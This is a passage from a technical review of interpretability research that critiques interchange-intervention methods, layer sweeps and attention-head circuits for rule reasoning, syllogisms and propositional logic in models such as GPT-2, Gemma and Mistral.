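The proof doesn't establish whether such a function can be learned from a limited number of examples, so Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation with a reversible neural network and scored it on held-out data. On the equality task, rotations worked much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, as Geiger and colleagues had found. With the reversible network, scores were nearly perfect in all three layers, so they no longer suggested that the variables were located in the earlier layers. Even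 when the network being analysed had random weights, the score was above 80 per cent.

In one procedure, the variable that stores the first object scored about 50 per cent with every kind of alignment. Further experiments suggested that the activations contain the object's identity but that the flexible function was too small to extract it. A low score can therefore result from a limited alignment as well as from a flawed hypothesis.

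They also tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The procedure has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet the procedure aligned perfectly with models of every size before training, when their weights were random.

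The largest model began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps. An alignment function with eight layers scored close to 100 per cent at every stage, including before training, so its score did not depend on whether the model had learned the task. Functions with one or two layers reached that level only as training advanced. Rotations came close to it only for the fully trained model, and their score rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy.

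#### What a limit on the alignment restores

Restricting the alignment to rotations blocks this proof, because a rotation can't look up an arbitrary answer for each combination of inputs. But the restriction also makes the conclusion depend on the linear representation hypothesis. DAS will miss a variable that the model stores in some other form. If the researcher allows more complicated functions, a high score soon means little. Sutter and colleagues call this the *non-linear representation dilemma* and offer no principled way to choose how flexible the alignment should be.

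Researchers faced the same choice with probes. Some used control tasks, while others reported accuracy against complexity instead of a single score. Researchers can apply both ideas to alignments by training the same alignment on a model with random weights and by reporting the simplest function that achieves a given score.

Testing on new prompts puts another limit on alignments that work by looking up answers, since there is no reason to expect them to work on inputs unlike their training data. The random LLaMA model's score fell to 0 on changed prompts, but that control used rotations, and a more flexible function might generalize further.

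The choice between directions and more flexible alignments matters for the carry in two-digit addition. Directions have failed to reveal the carry, and Mueller and colleagues hope that more complex features will. A flexible alignment could well raise the score, but this would be evidence that Gemma or Llama computes a carry only if the same method failed on an untrained model of the same size.

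## If-then rules and "all" rules, layer by layer

Wu and colleagues located the price comparisons in Alpaca by making the same swap at many layers and comparing the scores. This is called a *layer sweep*, and researchers usually plot the scores as a curve against depth. In *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models* (2026), the final version of the study that supplied the Harry problem, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues ran sweeps on "if" rules, such as "If Dave is nice then he is happy", and "all" rules, such as "All blue things are nice". They concluded that language models process the two very differently. The curves for the two kinds of rule do differ, but the model's left-to-right design and the choice of test questions partly determine the shape of any such curve.

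### How to read a layer sweep

Take a toy left-to-right model with four layers that solves the Harry problem like this:

1. Layer 1 processes each token separately.
2. In layer 2, a head at the full stop after the rule (position 9) copies the consequent from "round" (position 8).
3. In layer 3, a head at the question mark (position 13) copies the consequent from the full stop.
4. In layer 4, the question mark combines the consequent with the fact and the rule's condition, which have reached it by other routes, and produces the answer.

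The source inputs differ from the base inputs only in the consequent, for example "Tall people are kind". In 20 of 100 pairs Harry is short, so the answer is Unknown with either consequent and the no-effect baseline is 20 per cent. Each swap replaces one layer's output at one position:

| Swap after layer | IIA at "round" | IIA at the full stop | IIA at the question mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20% | 20% |
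| 2 | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 20% | 100% |

After layer 1, a swap at "round" works because the full stop has not yet copied the word. After layer 2, the swap does nothing because the full stop already holds the base's consequent and no later head reads from position 8. The score at the question mark follows the opposite curve, rising when the consequent arrives and then staying high. At the full stop, the score peaks while the consequent is passing through.

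The bottom row would look much the same for any left-to-right model that reads its answer from the question mark. No attention heads remain after the last layer, so the score there at every earlier position must equal the no-effect baseline. A sweep at an early token therefore measures its own baseline if it runs to the last layer. The important number at each layer is how far the score lies above that final value.

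A fall in the curve shows the layer at which information moves to another token, but not whether the model reasons at that layer. In the toy model, the score at "round" falls at layer 2, but the model combines the rule with the fact only in layer 4. A different model could conclude at the full stop in layer 2 that Harry is round and then pass that conclusion on, and its sweep would give the same table. To tell the two apart, a researcher could replace the full stop's activation after layer 2 with the one from "Harry is short. Tall people are round." The first model would still answer True, because its full stop holds only the rule's consequent. The second would change its answer to Unknown, because its full stop holds a conclusion that depends on the fact.

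The fall also doesn't have to mark the last layer that reads the token. If one head copies the consequent in layer 2 and another copies it in layer 5, a swap after layer 2 leaves the model with two conflicting copies, and the first may determine the answer. A gradual fall can mean that the copying happens at different depths in different problems.

Researchers can also test for a handover directly. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) intervened on attention edges, the links through which one position draws on another. They identified two critical points in the flow of information to the prediction in factual recall. The timing of a handover also depends on the prompt. *Recall and Regurgitation in GPT2* reports that the average layer at which information moves to the final token in GPT2-XL differs between types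 of prompt. Two sweeps can therefore fall at different depths because their prompts differ in type, even if the model applies its rules in the same way.

### RuleTaker and the three models

Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, created RuleTaker to test whether language models can learn to reason over rules stated in English. A program generates facts and rules in a formal logic, works out what follows, and uses templates to turn everything into English sentences. Their trained models reached 99 per cent accuracy, and at least 95 per cent on problems that needed substantially longer chains of rules than any in training. *Breaking the Language Barrier* (2023) describes the collection as five sets of 100,000 examples that differ in depth, the number of inference steps the questions need. At depth 0, the answer is one of the stated facts.

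The original questions are answered only True or False, under the *closed-world assumption* that anything that doesn't follow from the text is false. If the text says only that Harry is tall and that short people are round, "Harry is round" is False. *ProofWriter* (2020), which reuses and extends the RuleTaker data, also has an *open-world* version, in which the answer is Unknown. Chauhan and colleagues use three answers, which match the open-world version, but they cite only RuleTaker.

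They tested three models:

| | GPT-2 small | DeepSeek-Coder | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 1.3 billion | 2 billion |
| Layers in the model | 12 | 24 | 18 or 26, depending on the version |
| Last layer in the plots, counting from 0 | 11 | about 21 | about 17 |
| Accuracy without extra training | 27% | 44% | 45% |
| Accuracy with in-context learning | 32% | 44% | 44% |
| Accuracy after extra training | 96% | 93% | 96% |
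| Parameters changed in training | All | Small added matrices | Small added matrices |

Guessing among three answers would score about 33 per cent, so none of the models could do the task reliably at first. Chauhan and colleagues then trained each on 80 per cent of the data. For the two larger models they used LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The sweeps therefore show what these models do after training on one narrow task. Zhang and colleagues found with BERT that such training can produce high accuracy without the model learning to apply the rules.

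#### Which Gemma?

The plots probably show the first-generation Gemma 2B model, although the paper's appendix names Gemma-2 2B and its references cite the Gemma 2 report. The plots end near layer 17, which fits the 18 layers of the first-generation model (*Gemma*, 2024) better than the 26 layers of the second-generation 2B model (*Gemma 2*, 2024). The names are easy to mix up. For example, *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) lists the first-generation model as "gemma-2b" and the second as "gemma-2-2b". The plots could also show Gemma 2 with its last eight layers left out.

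Google trained the 2B version of Gemma 2 by *distillation*, in which a small model learns from the predictions of a larger one. Chauhan and colleagues suggest this as one reason Gemma behaves differently from the other two models, but the explanation doesn't apply if they used the first Gemma.

Their table of architectures contains other errors. It lists GPT-2 as "Post-LN", meaning that the model rescales activations after each attention or MLP component. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019) describes GPT-2 as rescaling them before each component, so all three models should be listed as "Pre-LN". The table also has the attention entries for DeepSeek and Gemma the wrong way round. It lists DeepSeek's attention heads as sharing some of their computation and Gemma's as not sharing, but *DeepSeek-Coder* (2024) lists ordinary multi-head attention, which has no sharing,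 for the 1.3B model, and the heads in both 2B Gemmas do share. These errors don't change any measured score, but they weaken explanations that rely on the table.

### Full stops as summary points

In a left-to-right model, the full stop is the first token that can draw on the whole sentence before it, which makes it a convenient place to collect the sentence's content. In *GPT-2 Small Fine-Tuned on Logical Reasoning Summarizes Information on Punctuation Tokens* (2024), Chauhan and Geiger reported that GPT-2 small, after training on RuleTaker, gathers crucial information about facts and rules at the full stops. They described punctuation tokens as possible "summary points" for the text before them.

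The later study tested this with swaps in all three models. In one example, the base begins "Dave is nice. Fiona is grey." and the source begins "Ben is purple. Adam is cool." The researchers replaced the base's activation at the first full stop with the source's and asked "Is Ben purple?" The base never mentions Ben, so if the model answers True, the activation at the full stop must have carried both the person and the property. In a separate sweep, they swapped all the words of the first sentence but not the full stop.

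| Site | GPT-2 | DeepSeek | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words of the first sentence | High at first, then a steep fall | High at first, with a large drop at layer 4 | High at first, then a steep fall |
| First full stop | Peak at layer 4 | Just above 20%, then about 60% at layer 4, then 20% again | Almost no effect |

The 2025 preprint reports that in GPT-2, the score for the words stops falling at the layer where the score for the full stop peaks. The toy model shows the same pattern, with the words losing their influence once the full stop has taken over their content. Chauhan and colleagues likewise suggest that content moves from the first sentence to its full stop in the first four layers. The second sentence and its full stop showed a similar pattern.

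DeepSeek's curve starts and ends at about 20 per cent, so this is probably close to its no-effect baseline, and the peak is about 40 points above it. The brief peak suggests that the full stop holds information only briefly before passing it to later tokens. If later tokens kept reading from it throughout the network, swaps there would keep working well beyond layer 4. The drop puzzled the researchers, who had expected the score at the full stop to stay high.

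They suggest that models with shorter context windows (the amount of text a model can take in) may depend more on punctuation, and they rank GPT-2's window as the shortest, then DeepSeek's, then Gemma's. But their table lists 1,000 tokens for GPT-2, 8,000 for Gemma and 16,000 for DeepSeek. The explanation therefore fails, because DeepSeek has a clear peak even though its window is the longest, and Gemma shows almost no effect with a shorter one.

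#### What zeroing adds

Chauhan and colleagues also ran the zeroing tests described earlier, which check whether punctuation is necessary or sufficient for a correct answer. In GPT-2, the full stops and the question mark were together both necessary and sufficient in five of the twelve layers. Taken separately, they gave these results:

| Tokens in GPT-2 | Layers where keeping only these tokens gives high accuracy | Layers where zeroing only these tokens gives low accuracy |
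|---|---|---|
| Question mark | 4 and 7–11 | 4 and 7–11 |
| Full stops | 7 | 0–4 |

In DeepSeek, punctuation was both necessary and sufficient only in the first layer. In Gemma, it was sufficient in layers 12, 15 and 17 but not necessary in any of them.

If GPT-2's answer comes from the question mark's position, the last-layer results for that position follow from the architecture. The more interesting result is that the question mark is already sufficient at layer 7, with four layers remaining. By then, it seems to contain all the information the answer requires.

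The result for full stops at layer 7 is harder to believe. The researchers suggest that information moves from the full stops to the question mark in that layer. But the prompt gives the facts and rules before the question, so the full stops that end those sentences can't contain anything about the question. If every other activation is zero, the model has no information about what it has to answer. Unless the question itself contained a full stop, high accuracy here must come from something else, such as one answer being correct for most of the problems.

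Gemma's result for layer 17 raises the same suspicion. If this is the last layer and the model reads its answer from a single token, one of the two zeroing tests must make it give the same answer to every problem. If that token is a punctuation mark, the test is zeroing punctuation, yet accuracy did not fall enough for the researchers to call punctuation necessary. If it is any other token, the test is keeping only punctuation, yet they called punctuation sufficient. Either way, one repeated answer seems to score fairly well. The paper does not report how often each answer is correct, so readers can't tell how much of the accuracy after zeroing reflects preserved information. The swaps at the full stop are better evidence for summary points, because the scores peak clearly at layer 4 compared with the other layers in the same sweep.

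### The consequent of an "if" rule

For "if" rules, Chauhan and colleagues replaced the activation at the consequent, such as "happy" in "If Dave is nice then he is happy", with the activation at "great" in a rule about someone else. They had expected models to collect information in early layers and apply the rules in later ones. Instead, the swaps worked best at the start:

| Model | IIA at the first layer | Layer around which it falls | Approximate depth of the fall |
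|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | About 50% | 6 (to about 5%) | Halfway |
| DeepSeek | About 30% | 4 | A fifth of the way |
| Gemma | About 25% | 7 | Two-fifths of the way, if the model has 18 layers |

GPT-2's score stays low after layer 6, so its no-effect baseline is probably about 5 per cent and the early swaps have a real effect. The researchers take this to mean that GPT-2 processes the consequent in the first five layers, after which earlier activations already determine which consequent the model uses. The second part of this interpretation fits the toy model well, since by layer 6 other positions hold the consequent and changing the activation at its original position no longer matters.

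But their expectation about later layers may have been right. A sweep at the consequent can't detect whether the rule is applied later at another position, just as the sweep at "round" in the toy model misses the comparison in layer 4. A sweep at the question mark would show when the consequent, or a conclusion drawn from it, arrives there. The study reports swaps at sentences, full stops, subjects, adjectives, consequents and predicates, but none at the question mark.

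A starting score of 50 per cent is surprisingly low. Replacing a word's activation after the first layer is almost the same as replacing the word in the text, and a model that gets 96 per cent of the problems right should usually respond correctly to a new word. One possible reason for the low score is the ambiguity described earlier, that the new activation may also carry information about the source's person and condition. Another is that the model can't handle the altered problems. The researchers could have separated these explanations by changing the word in the text and measuring accuracy, which would also have shown the highest score to expect from a swap.

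The depth at which the fall occurs does not consistently increase or decrease with model size, since DeepSeek, the middle-sized model, has the earliest fall. The models also differ in architecture, original training data and training on RuleTaker, so these three curves can't isolate the effect of model size.

### The predicate of an "all" rule

Chauhan and colleagues call their result for "all" rules surprising. They replaced the activation at "nice" in "All blue things are nice" with the activation at "great" in "All green things are great", then asked "Are all blue things great?" In every model, the lowest IIA at any layer was about 40 per cent. In DeepSeek and Gemma, it was constant across layers. The researchers conclude that, whatever the layer, replacing the predicate makes the model answer in 40 per cent of cases as if the text contained the new one, and that DeepSeek and Gemma revisit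 the "all" rule "in equal measure in every layer".

The architecture makes this very unlikely. The question comes after the rule, so the model produces its answer at a later token than the predicate. A swap at the predicate after the last layer can't affect that token, so the score there is the no-effect baseline. In GPT-2, whose plot includes all twelve layers, a score of 40 per cent in the last layer would therefore mean that about 40 per cent of the expected answers match the model's answers without a swap. The only exception would be a classifier that uses every position at once, which the paper doesn't describe.

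Even before the last layer, equal revisiting would not produce a flat line. A change to an early activation remains in the residual stream, so it affects every later reading of that token, while a change in a late layer affects only the few readings still to come. Suppose that the toy model has a baseline of 40 per cent on a set of "all" rules:

| Swap after layer | The model reads the predicate only in layer 2 | The model reads it in layers 2, 3 and 4, each deciding a third of the other problems | The swap never has an effect |
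|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| 2 | 40% | 80% | 40% |
| 3 | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| 4 | 40% | 40% | 40% |

A model that kept returning to the predicate would have the steady decline in the middle column. DeepSeek and Gemma have flat lines, so the simplest explanation is that the swap didn't change either model's score at any depth.

This is an inference from the design of the models. Neither version of Chauhan and colleagues' paper reports a no-effect baseline that could settle it. The baseline would be easy to estimate, because each entry in their dataset contains both the correct answer for the base and the answer expected after the swap. For a model that makes no mistakes, the baseline would be the share of entries in which these two answers agree. If this share is about 40 per cent for "all" rules and 5 per cent for "if" rules, the difference in the lowest scores comes from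 the test questions.

The argument has two gaps. DeepSeek's plot seems to end two layers before the model does, and if the researchers used Gemma 2 after all, its plot ends eight layers early. Even if the plotted line is flat, a model could therefore read the predicate in the missing layers, though it would still not be revisiting the rule in every layer. A swap could also correct as many answers as it spoils, which would leave the average unchanged.

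#### How a swap that does nothing could score 40 per cent

The definition of the expected answer offers one possible explanation. The researchers describe it as the model's answer after a complete switch to the source's logic. They used some questions to test whether the base's information had gone and others to test whether the source's had arrived. For their example, questions of both kinds could look like this:

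| Question | Answer on the base | Answer if only the predicate changes | Answer on the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are all blue things nice? | True | Unknown | Unknown |
| Are all blue things great? | Unknown | True | Unknown |

A swap of the predicate should produce the answers in the third column. If these are the target answers in the dataset, a swap that has no effect scores zero. If the targets are the source's own answers, the second question counts as a success even when the swap has no effect, because its answer was already Unknown. The baseline would then be 40 per cent if two-fifths of the questions were of that kind. It is unclear from the paper which answers the researchers used. The dataset for "if" rules would need a different mix of questions to have a baseline of only 5 per cent, and it could have one, because the researchers built a separate dataset for each kind of rule.

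#### What the comparison compares

GPT-2 is the only model in which the score for "all" rules varies with depth. The researchers describe the same general pattern in GPT-2 for both kinds of rule, with high scores in early layers and lower ones later. The main difference is the score at which each curve ends. So there is only weak evidence that GPT-2 processes the two kinds of rule differently, and it is the only model in which swapping the predicate visibly works.

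The test questions also differ. To answer "Is Dave great?", the model must combine a rule with a fact about Dave. "Are all blue things great?" is about the rule itself, so the model can answer by checking whether the text states that rule. Ordinary RuleTaker questions are about particular facts, and a model trained on those may not handle questions about whole rules well.

"If" and "all" don't even reliably mark a difference in logic. *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability* (2021) explains that RuleTaker has grounded rules, which are about one named individual, and quantified rules, which apply to anything that meets the condition. "If Dave is nice then he is happy" is grounded. "If someone is quiet then they are young", from one of the swap examples, is quantified and means the same as "All quiet people are young". *Logically Consistent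 Adversarial Attacks for Soft Theorem Provers* (2022) describes both kinds of rule as implications that a template turns into English, and quantified rules need not contain the word "all".

A fairer test would use "If someone is tall then they are round" and "All tall people are round" with the same facts, question and new consequent. If the two curves still differed after subtracting their baselines, the difference would come from the wording. Comparing "If Harry is tall then he is round" with "If someone is tall then they are round" would instead test the difference between rules about one person and rules about everyone.

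### Swapping one layer for another

Chauhan and colleagues also compared the two kinds of rule by *layer swapping*, which uses only one input. They replace the model's activations after one layer, at all positions, with its activations after another layer from the same run. Putting the activations from layer 3 in place of those from layer 5 makes the model skip layers 4 and 5. Doing the reverse makes it run those two layers twice. If the answer stays the same, the skipped layers weren't essential, or repeating the layers did no harm.

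The researchers used only problems that the model had answered correctly and measured how much the swap changed the logit of the correct answer. In GPT-2 and Gemma, the middle layers were the hardest to replace. In DeepSeek, the layers became more interchangeable when the prompt contained reasoning rules. Layers were easier to exchange on problems with "all" rules than on problems with "if" rules, where they had more specific functions. The researchers speculate that "if" rules may be harder for the models.

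This result does not depend on the expected answers in the interchange dataset, so it is separate evidence of a difference between the two sets of prompts. But if the "all" questions only require the model to find a sentence in the text, they may need fewer layers, which would produce the same result without any special procedure for "all" rules. Layer swapping also doesn't use a source input with a different rule, so it can't test whether a particular activation holds the condition or the consequent.

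The scores are hard to interpret. The methods section defines them as differences between logits, while the plot caption describes them as correlations between layers, with high values for harmless swaps. The text and the plots are also inconsistent about which axis shows the altered layer, so a reader can't tell whether a given point represents skipping layers or repeating them.

### Syntax or reasoning?

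Chauhan and colleagues call their interpretations speculative and caution that the effects may come from general processing of syntax rather than anything specific to reasoning. Any left-to-right model that uses a word from the middle of a sentence has to move information about that word to later positions, so the score for a swap there would fall in the same way if the model were translating the sentence or counting its adjectives.

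The caveat applies especially to the early layers, where most of the changes occur. *Causal Interventions on Causal Paths*, a study of cause and effect in sentences, located the processing of causal syntax in the first two or three layers of GPT-2 small. A drop at layer 4 or 6 could therefore come soon after the model has processed the sentence's structure and before it uses the rule.

To separate syntax from reasoning, the researchers propose swapping whole rules, for example replacing "if" with "if and only if". Suppose the text says that Harry is round and that he is round if he is tall. The answer to whether he is tall is Unknown, because he could be round for another reason. If the rule instead says he is round if and only if he is tall, the answer is True. A swap at a site should produce this change if the site holds the logical relation between "tall" and "round", but not if it holds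 only the words.

The extra words in "if and only if" would shift every later token, so the activations would no longer line up. Comparing "if" with "only if" in sentences of equal length would avoid most of this problem. "Harry is round only if he is tall" is one word longer than "Harry is round if he is tall", but adding a neutral word such as "just" before "round" in the shorter sentence could make up the difference. The two prompts would then have nearly the same surrounding words, and swapping activations at the full stop could test whether the model has stored the direction of the rule.

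## Syllogisms and propositional logic in pretrained models

Chauhan and colleagues traced rules through models they had trained on RuleTaker. Three other groups chose problems short enough for a language model to solve without training on the task. All three traced the answers back through the network by overwriting activations, mainly to find which attention heads matter and in what order.

### How GPT-2 completes a syllogism

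A syllogism draws a conclusion from two premises that share a term. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, used the form that logicians call Barbara:

> All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are

The correct next token is C. The likely mistake is B, the *middle term*, because the text has already continued "All A are" with B. Kim and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the model gave C a higher probability than B, so guessing between the two would score 50 per cent. GPT-2 medium, with 345 million parameters and 24 layers, scored 67 per cent. The main dataset contained 90 problems with random capital letters as terms.

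The researchers corrupted these problems in two ways, then restored activations from the original run and measured the logit difference between C and B. The first corruption changes only the second B, so the prompt becomes "All A are B. All D are C". The premises no longer share a term, so restoring an activation should help only if it carries information about the link between them. The second corruption replaces every letter, which reveals the heads that carry particular letters to the end of the prompt.

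These are the main heads they found, where 5.8 means head 8 in layer 5:

| Layers | Heads | Where they write | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–7 | 5.8, 6.1, 6.15, 7.2 | Second B | Match it to the first B |
| 9–12 | 9.9, 11.1, 12.1 | Final "are" | Copy B from the first premise |
| 11 | 11.10 | C | Reads the second B and writes a signal against B |
| 14–18 | 14.14, 15.14, 18.12 | Final "are" | Copy information from the position of C |
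| 19 | 19.1 | Final "are" | Draws on A and the second B, and favours C over B |

GPT-2 initially favors repeating the opening premise, and later attention heads correct this. The correction depends on head 11.10. To see what this head outputs, the researchers multiplied its weight matrices by the matrices that convert between tokens and vectors. They found that, for each of the 26 letters, attending to the letter lowers that letter's score.

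To test the whole circuit, they replaced the outputs of attention heads with averages. Removing the circuit's heads one after another lowered the logit difference, and keeping only those heads restored it completely. The circuit also passed both tests when the prompts used numbers instead of letters, or "Each ... is" instead of "All ... are". However, the first test, which checks whether the heads are necessary, is easy to pass because any loss of performance counts, and removing a model's most influential heads will usually cause some.

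#### Deduction or elimination?

Kim and colleagues describe the mechanism as error correction and note that a human expert would reason differently, by applying rules of inference. The circuit may not be following the link between the premises at all. Two procedures give the right answer here:

- *chaining*: find the premise about B and output what it says about B
- *elimination*: ignore the subject, cross out the term that occurs in both premises, and output the one that remains

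Changing the second B to D both breaks the link and removes the repetition, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A prompt such as "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are" could separate them, because B still occurs in both premises but it doesn't follow that all A are C. A model that works by elimination would still favour C.

The tests on other kinds of syllogism leave the same gap. The researchers tried all 15 forms that are valid whatever the terms mean, and in every one of them the answer is C and the repeated term is B. Words such as "some" and "no" never affect which letter is correct. Elimination would therefore solve all 15, but GPT-2 medium often fails:

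| Form | Example | Accuracy | Circuit necessary | Circuit sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datisi | Some B are A. All B are C. Therefore, some A are C. | 84% | Yes | Yes |
| Disamis | All B are A. Some B are C. Therefore, some A are C. | 68% | Yes | Yes |
| Dimaris | All B are A. Some C are B. Therefore, some A are C. | 68% | Yes | Yes |
| Barbara | All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are C. | 67% | Yes | Yes |
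| Celarent | All A are B. No B are C. Therefore, no A are C. | 59% | Yes | No |
| Darii | Some A are B. All B are C. Therefore, some A are C. | 43% | Yes | Yes |
| Camestres | No A are B. All C are B. Therefore, no A are C. | 4% | No | No |

The paper claims that the circuit is necessary and sufficient for every form with at least 60 per cent accuracy. This is true of the top four forms, none of which contains a negation, but the threshold is less meaningful than it sounds. If each form had 90 problems, Barbara and Celarent would differ by only seven correct answers. The circuit also passes both tests on Darii, where the model scores the wrong letter higher on average, so "sufficient" there means that the circuit reproduces the model's mistake.

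#### When the letters become words

Letters have no meaning, so the model's general knowledge can't help or mislead it. To bring that knowledge in, Kim and colleagues built two more sets of 90 problems with the same logical form. One has true premises, for example that all men are humans and all humans are mortal. The other has false ones, for example that all pilots are people and all people are blond.

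Removing the circuit found with letters lowered performance on both sets. Keeping only that circuit recovered much of the performance when the premises were true but not when they were false, so the model must rely on other heads when the premises are false.

In another test they changed only the subject, such as "men", which has no bearing on whether the last word should be "mortal" or "humans". The change made no difference on average with letters, but with words it lowered the logit difference by 0.66, about three times its original value, so the model went from slightly preferring the right word to preferring the middle term. The effect varied widely between problems, with a standard deviation of 1.27.

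Kim and colleagues conclude that world knowledge contaminates the reasoning circuit through additional heads. The subject test supports the claim of contamination, because the answer clearly depends on which words appear together. The test doesn't show which heads are responsible, and the search for heads that carry words to the end gave noisier results than the search with letters.

#### Other sizes and families

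Average accuracy over the three sets increased more than fivefold from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium, so the researchers chose the medium model. They found similar patterns of suppression in GPT-2 small, large and XL, but in the small model the restored activations pushed the model toward the wrong answer in the test that replaces every letter. In larger models, more heads contributed and their roles were harder to separate. GPT-2 XL was less accurate than GPT-2 large with letters but more accurate with words. The researchers suggest that world knowledge has more influence in larger models, though they didn't test this directly.

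They repeated the patching in three other families:

| Model | Letters | True premises | False premises | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 19% | 2% | 2% | Erratic |
| Pythia-160M | 0% | 12% | 21% | Erratic |
| Pythia-410M | 99% | 40% | 51% | Similar to GPT-2 medium |
| Pythia-1B | 30% | 31% | 43% | Similar to GPT-2 medium |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100% | 81% | 70% | Similar to GPT-2 medium |
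| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 96% | 90% | Suppression at the last token |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 99% | 90% | Suppression at the last token |

The pattern evidently isn't enough to solve the problems. Pythia-1B has it but ranks the middle term above the correct answer in 70 per cent of the letter problems, while the smaller Pythia-410M gets nearly all of them right. The researchers also picked the suppression head in each model by hand, using its patching score and position, which makes a match easier to find. A comparison with a GPT-2 medium given extra training on argumentative texts is more reassuring. Its patterns were almost the same as the original's, so the circuit probably comes from the general training.

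### Finding the rule that a question needs

Both premises of a syllogism are relevant, but a model reading a longer text also has to work out which rule to use. Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A Implies B* by adding a second, irrelevant rule.

In a typical problem, the rules are "A or B implies C" and "D implies E". The facts are that A and D are true and B is false, and the question is whether C is true.

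The prompt starts with four or six solved examples, which lead the model to answer with a short proof, here "A is true. A or B implies C; C True." The study focuses on the first token of this proof. To output A, the model has to find the rule that concludes C, look up both its conditions, and choose the true one. When the models made errors on such problems, this token was already wrong.

Mistral-7B solved about 70 per cent of the problems that asked about the "or" rule, and Gemma-2-9B solved about 83 per cent. Hong and colleagues also studied Gemma-2-27B on a version of the problems that includes "and". They report its accuracy as 86 per cent in the main text but nearly perfect in the appendix.

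#### Four families of heads

The source input asks about E instead of C, so its proof should start with D. The researchers copied one head's output at a time from the source run into the base run. They measured how far this moved the logits from A towards D, as a share of the distance between the two runs. Swapping MLP outputs had little effect except in the first layer.

They then took the important heads apart. A head sets its attention weights by comparing a *query* vector at the position it writes to with a *key* vector at each earlier position, and it copies the *value* vectors. Swapping these separately shows whether the question changes where the head looks or what it copies. In Gemma-2-9B, the example goes through four steps:

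1. At "C" in the question, *rule-locating heads* search the rules. Head 19.11 puts over 85 per cent of its attention on the variable that the right rule concludes.
2. At the colon before the answer, *mover heads* collect the result. Head 23.6 looks mainly at the variable in the question whichever variable it is, so only its value vectors matter.
3. Also at the colon, *fact-processing heads* look up the facts. Head 26.12 puts about 60 per cent of its attention on "A is true".
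4. *Decision heads* then select the letter. Head 30.9 puts about 80 per cent of its attention on A when the model answers correctly.

| Family | Layers in Gemma-2-9B | Layers in Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | 19–23 | 9–14 |
| Mover | 20–24 | 13–15 |
| Fact-processing | 24–26 | 14–16 |
| Decision | 28–30 | 17–19 |

The circuit in Gemma-2-9B has 13 heads. To test whether they suffice, the researchers ran the model on one prompt while they froze all other heads at their values from the prompt with the other question. A score of 1 means that the model prefers the correct token as strongly as usual, and −1 means that it prefers the other prompt's token just as strongly:

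| Heads that respond to the actual question | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| The whole circuit | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| The circuit without rule-locating heads | −0.97 | −1.02 |
| The circuit without mover heads | −0.40 | −0.99 |
| The circuit without fact-processing heads | 0.17 | −0.25 |
| The circuit without decision heads | −1.11 | −0.89 |

These results are strong for so few heads, but they cover only part of the task. Both prompts contain the same rules and facts, so the frozen heads still supply everything the model has computed about them. Thirteen heads are enough to make the answer change with the question, but Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the circuit leaves out earlier processing and that erasing the information in lower layers could break it.

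#### Testing one step at a time

Two further experiments target individual steps. In the first, the source lists the rules in the opposite order, which leaves the answer unchanged. Replacing only the key vectors in the rules section with those from the source should make the rule-locating heads attend to the wrong rule. As predicted, swapping the keys these heads use weakened the correct answer most.

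The second experiment reverses the facts to "A is false. B is true", so the proof should start with B. In Mistral-7B, swapping the keys that a group of four heads in layer 16 uses to attend to the facts moved the logits 34 per cent of the way to B. The group includes two of the fact-processing heads, and no other keys had a comparable effect. Swapping the query vector of one decision head moved the logits about 28 per cent of the way, which suggests that the decision heads depend on the output of the fact-processing heads.

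Hong and colleagues call the models' reasoning "lazy" because the circuit becomes active only after the question. Their search could hardly have found an earlier circuit, because the base and source prompts are identical up to the question. The proof format also favours computation after the question, since a model that had already concluded that C is true would still have to look up which fact to name first. The experiment with reversed facts is better evidence for laziness, because it shows heads at the end of the prompt attending to the facts.

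Hong and colleagues analyzed Gemma-2-27B only partially because their computing power was limited. They found the same four families of heads, but some fact-processing heads influence the output directly instead of going through the decision heads. The researchers also swapped activations between problems with "or" and "and". When A is true and B is false, an "or" proof starts with A, while an "and" proof starts with B, because B is the condition that fails. Two of the heads that affected this choice, both in layer 23, attend to the word "and" or "or". The researchers found no such heads in the 9B model, but they had tested it only on "or" problems, which give a head no "and" to distinguish from "or".

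A small three-layer model trained only on these problems answered every test problem correctly, but solved them in a different way. When the question was about the rule with a single condition, the answer was already present at the question's variable after layer 2. Layer 3 used a direction in the activation there to determine which kind of rule the question was about, and reversing the direction's sign made layer 3 behave as if the question were about the other rule. Circuits in models trained on a single logical task may therefore be weak evidence about how general-purpose models work.

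### Following a fact to the answer

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, covered a wider range of logic. Their 20,000 pairs of problems use 11 laws, including De Morgan's, and about half need two steps because the model must first work out an intermediate variable. Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct had to answer True or False immediately. Qwen3-14B got every De Morgan problem right when the facts came first, but only 54 per cent of problems based on "A and not A", which is false whatever A is.

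In a typical pair, only one fact differs:

- original: "A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is" (True)
- altered: "A is True, B is True, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is" (False)

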